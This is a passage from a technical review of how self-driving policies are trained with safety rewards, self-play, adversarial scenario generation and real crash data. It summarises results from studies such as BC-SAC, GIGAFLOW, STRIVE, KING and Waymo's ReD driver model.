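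BC-SAC also covered only 88 percent of the distance the human drivers did. Slower driving could explain some of its safety but not all of it, because the policy trained on reward alone drove even less far and failed more often. That policy also swerved more and accelerated abruptly. In a separate experiment, adding a small reward for progress to BC-SAC made the car drive considerably farther without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the policy worse.

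Unlike cloning, BC-SAC could learn from a small set of difficult examples. After training on only the hardest 1 percent of segments, it failed in 3.61 percent of the hardest test scenarios, compared with 7.66 percent for cloning. However, its progress fell to 75 percent and varied widely between runs.

In *DeFIX*, Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues (2022) found where an imitation policy failed in the CARLA simulator. They rebuilt one of these situations, in which a stopped vehicle blocked the road, to train a second policy by reinforcement learning. A classifier then chose which policy should drive. Their reward, with weights set by experiment, deducted 1,500 for a collision and 100 for standing still for a minute.

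### Failures that the reward did not cover

Lu and colleagues sorted the failures in the difficult scenarios by type. They report a sample size of 80, but each method's counts add up to 40, so the counts are best read as shares of each method's failures.

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | Closed-loop imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object with the side of the car | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
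| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Entered a wrong lane or merged badly, and collided | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by a replayed vehicle after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 |

If these shares also hold for the hardest 1 percent of scenarios, clipping fell from about 1.7 to 0.5 percent of runs and road departures fell from about 0.8 to 0.1 percent, both of which the reward penalizes directly. But collisions from bad lane choices rose from zero to about 0.5 percent. The reward has no term for staying in the correct lane, so a policy can improve its score by moving into the oncoming lane to keep a meter away from parked cars. Imitation discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

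The largest group of BC-SAC's failures, 15 crashes, may be partly due to log replay, since a real driver behind the ego vehicle would usually brake when the ego vehicle slowed down. Some of these crashes would probably not happen on a real road. In others, the policy may have done something that would also surprise a real driver.

Training against replayed traffic can also produce a policy that relies on the recording. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained some policies this way in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. These policies had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of replayed scenes, but the collision rate was 0.8 to 1.2 percent when copies of the same policy controlled all the cars.

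### Practice in reconstructed streets

BC-SAC receives the positions of other road users directly, whereas *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that drives from camera images. Like SimScale, RAD uses 3D Gaussian splatting to build its simulator. The simulated scenes come from 4,305 recordings of dense, risky traffic, with 3,968 used for training and 337 for testing.

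RAD first learns from 2,000 hours of human driving, then alternates between reinforcement learning in the reconstructed scenes and further imitation. The reward penalizes four events: hitting a moving road user, hitting a stationary object, straying too far from the human driver's position, and straying too far from the human driver's heading. Any of these ends the drive, partly because the rendered images become unreliable afterward.

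After further training, the policy collided in 22.9 percent of the test scenes with imitation alone and 14.3 percent with reinforcement learning alone. Four reinforcement learning steps for every imitation step gave the lowest collision rate, 8.9 percent. At eight to one, the rate was 12.5 percent, but the difference is only 12 scenes and could be due to chance. The version labeled reinforcement learning alone also used human data, because it began with a policy trained by imitation and two of its four penalties depend on the human's path.

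Without the penalty for hitting moving road users, collisions occurred in 23.8 percent of scenes, about the same as with imitation alone. Removing either of the two penalties for departing from the human's path raised the rate less, to between 15 and 17 percent.

RAD also uses extra training objectives that specify how the car should respond to danger. If the car hits something ahead, they make braking more likely, and if something hits it from behind, they favor accelerating. An obstacle on the left favors steering right. Without any of these objectives, the collision rate was 24.9 percent, slightly worse than with imitation alone. In this experiment, a penalty for crashing achieved little until the training also specified the direction of the correction. The objectives are crude, however, because RAD uses collisions with moving road users to adjust only speed, so hitting a pedestrian does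 not directly teach the car to steer around one.

*AXE* (2026), an entry in a November 2026 driving competition, also trains by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in rendered scenes. At each half-second step, the car can earn up to 1 point for following the route. A collision, road departure or boundary crossing deducts 1 point and ends the drive, so the car also loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. Most of the crash penalty comes from this lost reward, so the same crash is penalized much less near the finish. Ignoring discounting and a smaller deduction, a crash with ten seconds left lowers the total by up to 21 points, and a crash on the last step lowers it by 1.

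Developers can avoid writing driving rules by rewarding the car for staying close to the human driver's position and speed, as *DriveMLP* (2026) does. This works only near the recorded path, so training stops when the car strays too far. Such a reward has no separate penalty for a crash. *PerlAD* (2026) reports a low driving score for a reward with only a distance term, and adds terms for collisions, lane keeping and progress. Its policy also improved when a larger share of its training scenes had traffic that reacted to the car.

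### Learning to drive by self-play

In *self-play*, copies of the policy also control the other road users, so they all react and improve together. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used it to train a policy without any human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users on a map and sends each to random destinations. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

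The reward's nine terms give points for reaching destinations, moving forward and keeping to the lane, and deduct them for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, uncomfortable movements, reversing and taking time. Unlike BC-SAC's reward, it penalizes faster collisions more. The weights vary between drivers, so some drive cautiously and others ignore red lights. The policy can't observe other drivers' weights and has to handle all these kinds of driver.

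Early in training, the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. In one test, they merged reliably from several highway lanes into one around an obstruction only after about 100 billion steps of experience. As they improved, most of their driving became routine, much like the driving in recordings of humans. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded about 80 percent of the samples, keeping those in which an action turned out noticeably better or worse than the critic had estimated.

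The finished policy averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash for US drivers, but the figures measure different things. All the simulated drivers used the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety, and the simulator did not include camera errors such as missing a pedestrian. In tests based on Waymo recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

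*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) added construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to self-play, and used recordings only as a source of road maps. On nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark of mostly ordinary driving, its policy scored 94.2 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW. On InterPlan, a set of rare situations such as accident sites and blocked lanes, it scored 70.9. The best earlier system, a rule-based planner, scored 63.7, and planners trained only by imitation scored between 4 and 37.

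These results are strong evidence that a policy can learn to handle rare situations without imitating human drivers in them. But the developers had to think of the situations first, and the ones they chose closely match the types in InterPlan. The policy's main weakness was progress along the route, as with BC-SAC. On a larger version of the test, it scored 67.1 for progress and 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions.

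*SHRED* (2026) extends self-play to pedestrians and cyclists, with separate rewards for them and for cars. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends it to cameras, training policies on simulated camera views with a version of DAgger. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) criticizes reward-based methods as "notoriously unstable to tune" and notes that they often perform worse outside their simulators. The truck developer PlusAI (2026) reports that it trains with self-play but also checks planned paths against fixed safety rules before the truck follows them.

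### What happens when a rule is missing

A reward for arriving quickly can conflict with traffic law. Suppose a future reward of 10 points loses 1 percent of its value for each second of delay, and the penalty for running a red light is 1 point. The car will wait 10 seconds, which reduces the reward by 0.96 points, but it will run the light rather than wait a minute, which reduces the reward by 4.5 points. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting red lights to 10 seconds during training. The policy still waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks, apparently because it had learned to react to the light regardless of how long it would last.

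In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with smaller networks and much less training. Their better policy, a Transformer, collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW in CARLA. Its overall driving scores were far lower (17 to 29, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW), mainly because it broke traffic rules and failed to finish routes.

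The Tartu policy exploited a loophole in its red-light penalty. The reward penalized crossing the stop line on red, but the simulator drew that line only across the lane entering the intersection. In about 16 percent of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because CARLA defines running a red light differently. GIGAFLOW seldom ran red lights, even though Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar, so a policy doesn't always exploit a loophole in its reward.

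The researchers deliberately included no reward for obeying stop signs, because their map didn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. In CARLA, the policy usually stopped only if another vehicle was coming. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 percent involved no vehicle that the car had to yield to, and 14 percent created a dangerous situation.

In a further test, the researchers put two cars on a collision course at a junction where only the car on the side road faced a yield line. The cars did not collide in any of the 63 scenarios, but the car on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. Hiding the yield line changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. This works when the other driver is a copy of the same policy, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

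The policy learned some behavior that was not rewarded. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests, although it often changed lanes late before left turns. It yielded to pedestrians walking over a crosswalk 85 percent of the time, usually by passing behind them, but stopped for only 39 percent of those waiting at the curb. Collision penalties discourage hitting someone in the car's path but do little to encourage stopping for someone who hasn't stepped out yet.

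The missing rules are not always easy to add. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalties for passing waiting pedestrians and for running a red light, which would close the loophole. But they have not found a general way for a program to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line. They propose learning rules like this from human drivers.

### What human data still adds

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data self-play needs. They used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a small policy by behavior cloning on human driving, then penalized the self-play policy for choosing actions that were unlikely under the cloned policy. The table shows results on 10,000 scenes in which the other road users replayed human driving.

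| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. An imitation policy trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 percent. However, road departures roughly doubled with the human data. Even the policies in the first row took their starting positions and destinations from recordings, though they did not learn how to drive from them.

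The human data also made crashes less severe. Serious injuries become much more likely when a crash changes a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The share of analyzed collisions above that level fell from 23.3 percent (about 20 of 86) without the human data to 2 percent (about 1 of 51) with it. The second figure is imprecise because so few crashesAre involved, but the difference is large. The reward penalizes every crash equally, so the improvement must come from imitation.

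Slower driving is a likely reason. The policies with human data kept larger gaps, yielded more often, and took 64 steps on average to reach their destinations, compared with 38 for those without. Discounting encourages a policy to arrive as soon as possible, which people usually do not need to do. The recordings contain hardly any information about how bad a serious crash is, but they do contain the speeds and distances that people choose partly to avoid one, and a policy can copy these without learning the reason for them.

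Human data can also show which of several workable conventions to follow. Two cars can avoid a collision whichever one yields, as in the Tartu test, but they need to agree on which one will. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by using a model trained on human driving to reward human-like actions during self-play.

A traffic model can drive more like people and still be less safe. Wu and colleagues report that a model trained by imitation scored higher for realism than TerraZero (0.766 compared with 0.740), but its vehicles collided ten times as often. On the 200 most difficult interactions that Cornelisse and colleagues could find, their policies, which used a little human data, still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of scenes. In some of those collisions, a replayed car cut in too suddenly for any driver to avoid it.

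## Dangerous scenarios from adversarial generation and real crashes

A policy that stays in its lane can still crash when another driver pulls out in front of it. Altering recorded drives moves the ego vehicle but leaves other traffic mostly unchanged, and practice with safety rewards is usually limited to the dangers that simulated traffic happens to produce. Developers can instead use *adversarial generation*, in which an optimizer searches for movements of other vehicles that make a policy crash, and then train the policy on the resulting scenes.

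### Turning a recorded scene into a crash

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, an optimizer that starts from eight seconds of real traffic. STRIVE keeps the first two seconds fixed and changes the other six.

It relies on a traffic model, a neural network that has learned from recordings how vehicles move. The model represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a short list of numbers, or latent vector, and decodes that vector into accelerations and turns that a real car could perform. The optimizer changes the vectors instead of the paths, so no vehicle can jump sideways. Each round of the search works as follows:

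1. Decode the vectors into paths for all the other vehicles.
2. Run the planner under attack in this traffic, and record where it drives.
3. Adjust a stand-in for the planner, inside the traffic model, until its path matches the real one. The real planner may be a closed program, but the optimizer can calculate how the stand-in's path responds to small changes.
4. Change the other vehicles' vectors slightly to lower a loss, which falls as one of them nears the stand-in and rises as the traffic becomes less plausible.

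The first part of the loss is the sum of δd² over all vehicles and moments, where d is a vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle and the weight δ is exp(−d) divided by the sum of exp(−d) over all vehicles and moments. With a single moment and three vehicles 2, 5 and 10 meters away, the weights are 95 percent, 5 percent and 0.03 percent. The optimizer therefore concentrates on the nearest vehicle, and nobody has to choose the attacker in advance.

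The plausibility part penalizes vectors that are improbable under the traffic model or far from the recording. Each vehicle's penalty is weighted by one minus its total δ, so the nearest vehicle in the example gets only 5 percent of the usual penalty. Rempe and colleagues deliberately weakened the penalty because they found it difficult to make any vehicle hit the planner with a large one. The traffic model's own training data contained no collisions, so the lack of crashes in driving records also makes synthetic crashes harder to generate.

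Finally, STRIVE keeps the attack fixed and searches for a path the ego vehicle could have taken to avoid the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scene. A rule-based planner collided in 27.4 percent of the optimized scenes, compared with 1.2 percent of the same scenes before optimization. STRIVE found a path that avoided the collision for 86.8 percent of the crashes.

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) starts from ordinary traffic in the CARLA simulator and adjusts the steering and acceleration of up to four vehicles, without using a learned traffic model. One objective is to bring the nearest of them closer to the ego vehicle, and two others are to keep them on the road and apart from each other. To save computing time, KING calculates how each command moves the attacking vehicle but ignores how the ego vehicle would react. It accounts for that reaction when it simulates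 the scene again in the next round. KING caused a collision in 82.5 percent of 240 scenes, compared with 68.3 percent for the best trial-and-error search method with the same computing budget.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Even a rule-based expert with exact information about the other vehicles failed in about 20 percent of KING's scenes. Hanselmann and colleagues dropped these scenes from training, as STRIVE would. If several cars box in the ego vehicle, a policy has no safe path to copy. In reinforcement learning with a fixed crash penalty, every action in such a scene leads to the same penalty, so training can't favor one over another. The scene is also useless for comparing planners, since they all fail it.

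This reasoning assumes that all crashes are equally bad. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second when an obstacle appears 10 meters ahead. Braking at 6 meters per second squared can't prevent the crash, but it lowers the impact speed to about 10 meters per second and removes more than half of the car's kinetic energy. A reward that depends on impact speed would teach the policy to brake here. A filter that keeps only solvable scenes removes this example, as do SimScale's checks.

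The filter can also accept scenarios it should reject. STRIVE searches for an escape using the attacker's complete path, including movements that haven't happened yet, so it can find one that no driver would have known to take.

### Training on the generated scenes

Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV, a policy trained by imitation on ordinary CARLA traffic. They collected about 300 scenes in which AIM-BEV crashed and the expert did not, and held back a fifth of them for testing. They then trained AIM-BEV further on the expert's driving. The last column of the table gives results from a separate test on 82 routes through busy intersections, with scenarios written by hand by CARLA's developers.

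| Further training | Collisions, held-out KING scenes | Collisions, busy intersections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary traffic | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| KING scenes | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

The fall from 100 percent exaggerates the benefit. The attacking vehicles repeat fixed paths that KING had fitted to the original policy's timing, so a policy that reaches the same spot half a second later may avoid a collision by luck. More training on ordinary traffic lowered the collision rate in this test by 43 percentage points, although it made AIM-BEV slightly worse at the intersections. The intersection results are better evidence because those scenes were not fitted to AIM-BEV, and training on KING scenes cut collisions there by more than half. After training on KING scenes alone, AIM-BEV completed slightly less of its routes, but mixing in ordinary traffic restored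 its progress.

Rempe and colleagues found a clearer conflict between safety in dangerous scenes and safety in ordinary ones. They used STRIVE's scenes to choose settings, such as maximum speed and acceleration, for their rule-based planner. Adding the dangerous scenes lowered the planner's collision rate in new dangerous scenes from 68.6 to 51.4 percent, but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. The remaining crashes in dangerous scenes were also faster, averaging 13.9 meters per second compared with 10.5.

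They then gave the planner two groups of settings and trained a classifier to switch between them. This brought the collision rate in ordinary scenes back to 4.6 percent while keeping most of the gain in dangerous scenes, at 54.3 percent. The attacks also exposed a design fault: the planner could not change lanes, so no settings could have prevented many of the other crashes.

### New attacks during training

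A policy can learn to avoid the particular attacks in a fixed set without becoming safer in general. *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore generates attacks throughout training. It is unrelated to CAT-K, the method for staying near a recording. *CAT* uses 500 Waymo recordings of complex interactions and trains the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions.

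For each scene, a motion-prediction network proposes likely paths for one other vehicle. CAT scores each path by multiplying its probability by the chance that it would hit the ego vehicle, which CAT estimates from the policy's latest drives through the same scene. Suppose the policy's five latest drives are equally likely. One path has a probability of 30 percent and would hit the ego vehicle in one of those drives, so it scores 0.06. Another has a probability of 10 percent but would hit the ego vehicle in four of them, so it scores 0.08 and CAT picks it. The full score also gives less weight to later collisions, because predictions become less reliable with time.

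CAT chooses attacks based on the policy's latest drives, so the attacks change as the policy does. Choosing from a list is also fast, whereas STRIVE needs six or seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles, which is too slow for millions of practice drives. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained policy drove more safely in new scenes, with both recorded and adversarial traffic. CAT relies on the probability term to keep attacks reasonable and doesn't separately check that the policy can escape, so a crash may be unavoidable in some practice drives.

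### Attacking a copy of the policy

Attacks on camera-based policies take much more computation, because each attempt needs realistic video. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (October 2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues needed about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to render one 5.4-second scene from six cameras. They estimate that searching for 50 attacks with the real policy in the loop would take about 4,300 GPU hours. They reduce the search to around 30 hours, plus 70 for rendering the finished scenes, by attacking a *surrogate*, a substitute for the policy that takes less computation and needs no images.

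Seyam and colleagues first examined why two existing policies, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, crash. In about 96 percent of each policy's collisions, its detector had found the other vehicle, so the fault seemed to lie in planning. The test for detection was fairly loose, since the detector only had to find the vehicle at least half of the time at distances of 5 to 35 meters. The test also doesn't rule out the weakness that Jeon and colleagues found in other policies, which predicted the movement of nearby vehicles too late.

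A surrogate can skip perception if perception mostly works. Seyam and colleagues copied the planning part of each network, froze it, and put a small network, the adapter, in front of it. The adapter receives the exact positions of vehicles and lanes. They trained it to produce the internal signals that the planning part normally gets from the cameras, and to make the surrogate's planned path match the real policy's. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 86 million for all of SparseDrive and 92 million for DiffusionDrive.

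The optimizer then adjusts the acceleration and steering of one vehicle so that it and the ego vehicle reach the same point on the surrogate's predicted path at the same time. Penalties keep the attacker on the road, away from other vehicles and within realistic limits. Because repeated searches tend to find the same attack, the method sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by timing and angle of approach, and keeps the closest one in each cell. It then uses only the closest attack in the whole grid, so each original scene supplies one.

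A geometric solver looks for an escape path, assuming the ego vehicle can't react for the first second. Seyam and colleagues rejected the 15 percent of attacks for which no path stayed at least 4 meters from the attacker. They chose that distance, and some of the rejected scenes may have been survivable with a narrower gap. For each remaining attack, the escape path with the most clearance became the one to copy.

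Each policy was trained on 50 scenes, which were repeated eight times and mixed with ordinary driving to make up about 14 percent of the training examples. Training changed only the planning part of each network. On ordinary recordings, the surrogates missed a little under half of the collisions in the real policies' plans. In the finished attack scenes, the real SparseDrive crashed in 32 of 50 and the real DiffusionDrive in 26.

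Seyam and colleagues tested the policies in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of scenes with a vehicle on a collision course. They compared training on 50 of their attacks with training on 50 scenes of each other kind. In "close passes", another vehicle comes near the recorded path without touching it, and the policy copies the human driver, who doesn't react.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
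|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery paths | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Close passes | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted threats | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks on the other policy | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same policy | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on recovery paths, which only move the ego vehicle, lowered the collision rates by 4.2 and 2.8 points. Training on attacks against the same policy lowered them by 15.8 and 18.3 points. The recovery method imitates SimScale with 50 scenes, whereas SimScale used more than 100,000, so the comparison shows how much each kind of scene helps at a small scale.

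The scripted threats also differed from the attacks in their escape paths. When Seyam and colleagues gave the scripted threats the same solved escapes as the attacks, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3 to 30.8 percent. The remaining 11.6-point gap between the scripted threats and the attacks is a fairer measure of what the attacks themselves add. Labeling every scripted scene with full braking gave a rate of 33.1 percent, nearly as good as the solved escapes. The researchers explain that stopping usually works when there is one attacker and no cross traffic.

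They conclude that the benefit comes from targeting the specific policy being trained. That is convincing for DiffusionDrive, whose gain fell from 18.3 points to 6.7 when it trained on attacks against SparseDrive instead. Those attacks helped it no more than scripted threats with solved escapes. But SparseDrive still gained 12.3 points, down from 15.8, when it trained on attacks against DiffusionDrive, so for SparseDrive the presence of a dangerous vehicle mattered more than which policy's weakness it exploited.

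### Normal driving and the choice of test

Neither policy became noticeably worse at normal driving. On ordinary recordings, SparseDrive's average distance from the human path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 meters, which is within the variation between training runs, and DiffusionDrive's barely changed. The share of planned positions that would collide fell slightly, from 0.094 to 0.088 percent for SparseDrive and from 0.079 to 0.071 percent for DiffusionDrive.

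These measurements are open-loop, however, and the same study shows that such tests can be misleading. Training on the close passes gave DiffusionDrive its best results in an open-loop test with adversarial traffic, but in closed loop it did slightly worse than with no extra training. A policy trained on data in which one in seven examples contains an attack might brake for harmless cars, which could cause a rear-end crash. NeuroNCAP can't detect this problem because its scenes contain a real threat. A closed-loop test in ordinary traffic could, but Seyam and colleagues did not run one.

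The training and test attacks both came from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, and both used a single threatening vehicle, with no pedestrians or cyclists in the training scenes. But the researchers trained on separate recordings, produced the images with a different method, and did not fit the training attacks to the test. The scripted threats matched two of NeuroNCAP's three categories and still helped less, so similar threat types can't explain the whole result.

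The gains varied by threat type. NeuroNCAP has stationary, frontal and side threats, and scores each out of 5. Both policies improved by about 1.5 points on side threats but much less on frontal ones. For SparseDrive, scripted threats (4.13) and close passes (4.28) both gave better frontal scores than the attacks (4.01). A developer worried about oncoming traffic would have reason to combine these methods.

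### Threats that ignore the policy's weaknesses

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, November 2026) also builds photorealistic threats but doesn't search for a policy's weaknesses. It reconstructs a recorded street with Gaussian splatting and picks a point that the ego vehicle will reach 5 to 15 seconds later. A path planner then sends another vehicle to that point, timed so that the recorded drive would end in a collision. To avoid the collision, the ego vehicle either follows a swerve computed by the same planner or slows along its route and stops short. Of 1,060 attempts on 53 streets, 979 produced a feasible threat. After selection and quality checks, 188 scenes remained, and the researchers used 100 of them for training.

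SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. UniAD, another camera-based policy, improved only from 66.7 to 65.2 percent, and it crashed more often in frontal and side encounters than before. Yet UniAD had learned to imitate the escapes well, as its open-loop error three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 to 2.0 meters on new scenes of the same kind.

Unlike UniAD, SparseDrive adjusts a small set of typical paths. Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive paths to the original 18. Without further training, this raised the collision rate to 57.0 percent, so having the right maneuvers available was not enough. The researchers suspect that the new paths made SparseDrive easier to teach than UniAD, but they haven't tested this.

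As SparseDrive improved, it got worse on ordinary recordings. Its error three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 to 1.62 meters, and the share of its plans that would collide by then rose from 0.23 to 0.34 percent. Its closed-loop results peaked after the second of five passes through the training data. The researchers report results for the version from that peak, which may make the method look better than it is.

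SparseDrive's initial collision rate is 52.7 percent in this study and 28.0 percent in the study by Seyam and colleagues, although both used NeuroNCAP. Their setups must differ, so only the changes within each study are comparable. SparseDrive's collisions fell by a relative 46 percent with these untargeted threats and 56 percent with attacks aimed at it. Both studies suggest that SparseDrive learns readily from many kinds of dangerous scenes, while other policies may need more careful targeting or hardly benefit.

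### Near-misses in place of attacks

In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, criticize adversarial methods for simulating drivers who try to hit others, which real drivers seldom do. They argue that the resulting traffic often looks unnatural and over-represents collisions while neglecting near-misses.

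STRIVE's design supports the first complaint, since it relaxes the plausibility penalty for the attacking vehicle. The second matters less for imitation than for testing, because a policy that copies an escape path is trained on a near-miss, even if the scene began as a crash. But the high proportion of attacks may still do harm. In the surrogate study, attacks made up about 14 percent of training examples, while Xu and colleagues kept only 0.03 percent of Waymo's miles as challenging driving. A policy could learn from such a mixture that other drivers are hostile.

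Waabi's alternative learns from examples what dangerous traffic looks like. Its training data include about 500 dangerous situations from real driving logs, 10,000 ordinary recordings, and 10,000 simulated scenes in which a scripted vehicle cuts in or brakes hard. One network compresses traffic into latent vectors, as in STRIVE. A second network learns to move the vectors of an ordinary scene toward those of dangerous scenes, and it can stop partway to produce a milder event. Users can also request ordinary, dangerous or very dangerous traffic.

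Gong and colleagues define a near-miss as a case where the shortest time to collision falls below 3 seconds without contact. Their generator produced near-misses about as often as STRIVE, or slightly more often, and its collision rate was below STRIVE's 7.0 percent. It worked best when 40 to 60 percent of the dangerous examples were real, producing near-misses in 58.3 percent of scenes. There were too few real examples to use alone, and the simulated ones were not realistic enough without them.

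People still decide what counts as danger in this system. Gong and colleagues wrote the scripts for the simulated vehicles and the rules that label a scene as dangerous based on movement and time to collision. They measured only the generated traffic and did not train a driving policy on it, so it remains unclear whether realistic near-misses would teach a policy more than attacks do.

The Waymo World Model produces a much wider range of unusual scenes. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. After further training on driving, it generates camera images and matching lidar, the laser measurements Waymo's cars use to judge distance. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

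Engineers can control these scenes by describing the weather or the whole scene in words, placing other road users and traffic lights, or changing the ego vehicle's route to see what would have happened. Changing the route is difficult with Gaussian splatting, which produces poor images when the car strays far from the recorded route. Waymo's model fills in the parts of the scene that no camera saw.

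Waymo says that this prepares its cars for rare situations before they meet them on the road. But its announcement includes no collision rates before and after such training, no comparison with other training data, no count of the scenes used for training and for testing, and no measure of how realistically the other road users behave. A generated elephant can look realistic without moving realistically, and a policy trained to avoid it might depend on how it moves.

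### Real collisions as training data

Developers could avoid synthesizing dangerous scenarios if they had enough records of real crashes. The best-known demonstration is *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), in which Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta flew a small drone into indoor obstacles about 11,500 times. This was practical because drone crashes are cheap. The researchers trained a network to distinguish images taken well before an impact from images taken just before one, and the drone then steered toward directions that looked clear. The crashes provided the labels, so nobody had to define danger or demonstrate an escape.

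In *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained a car-following policy on more than 11,000 simulated collisions. They collected these by having a policy trained by imitation follow a vehicle trained with reinforcement learning to cause rear-end crashes, and they kept the last second before each impact. The data include the gas and brake commands that led to each crash, but not the correct actions.

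Their network predicts two bell curves for each situation. One describes safe pedal commands, learned from two hours of good simulated driving, and the other describes commands that precede crashes. In situations from the crash data, training pushes the safe curve away from the unsafe one by increasing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If both curves have the same standard deviation σ, and their centers are μₛ and μᵤ, the divergence is

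(μₛ − μᵤ)² / 2σ².

For example, suppose commands range from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full gas) and σ is 0.1. If the unsafe center is 0.3 and the safe center is 0.2, the divergence is 0.5. Moving the safe center to −0.1, which is light braking, raises the divergence to 8, so the penalty trains the policy to brake.

But the formula rewards distance in either direction. Suppose the crash happened because the car braked too gently, at −0.3, and the safe center is −0.2. The divergence grows if the policy brakes even less. Crash data show which action failed, but not which would have worked. In car following, the better action is usually obvious when accelerating caused the crash. When a car has steered into something, the better choice might have been to steer the other way, brake, or do both.

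In tests against newly trained attackers, an ordinary imitation policy crashed 800 times on average, and the full method never did. Most of this improvement was possible without crash data, since a network that predicted a single curve, trained only on good driving, crashed 63 times. Predicting both curves without pushing them apart led to 51 crashes. The crash data therefore removed the last few dozen. In ten hours of ordinary highway driving, neither the full method nor the ordinary policy crashed, but the full method's shortest time gap to the car ahead was 1.13 seconds, compared with 1.74 for the ordinary policy.

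Many real collisions occur outside developers' own fleets, and researchers have assembled several public collections of dashboard-camera crash videos, mainly to study accident prediction. These videos show dangerous behavior that actually happened, whereas an optimizer may produce implausible behavior. But each video usually comes from one camera and lacks the driver's steering and pedal commands. People also choose which clips to share, so a collection may not reflect how often each kind of crash occurs.

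Simulation could make these videos more useful by letting a policy try different responses to a real crash. Waymo says its World Model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar, but its published examples are scenic drives in Norway and American national parks, not crashes.

Investigators can also reconstruct a crash from police records and physical evidence. In 2021, Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, which tested its own system in place of the human drivers. Reconstructions like these could also serve as training scenes, with the advantage over generated scenes that the real outcome, including who died, is on record. But there are few of them, and a policy trained on them would need many variations of each. Someone would have to invent those variations and the escape paths. A collection of fatal crashes also omits similar situations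 that a driver survived.

### Waymo's model of a human driver

In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a computer model of how a careful and competent person responds to a traffic conflict (Waymo, 2026). Waymo uses it as a benchmark for its own system's crash avoidance and doesn't describe using it for training. The company developed ReD with Delft University of Technology, and *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

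The model predicts many possible movements of another vehicle, initially favoring those that follow traffic rules. It gives higher scores to plans that maintain speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, keep a safe distance, and avoid collisions or, failing that, reduce the impact speed. When its current plan scores badly, a quantity called surprise builds up, and the model searches for a new plan once surprise reaches a threshold. In one simulation, it began to slow down 1.4 seconds after the car ahead braked. It took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, another 0.6 for surprise to reach the threshold, and 0.2 to move a foot between pedals.

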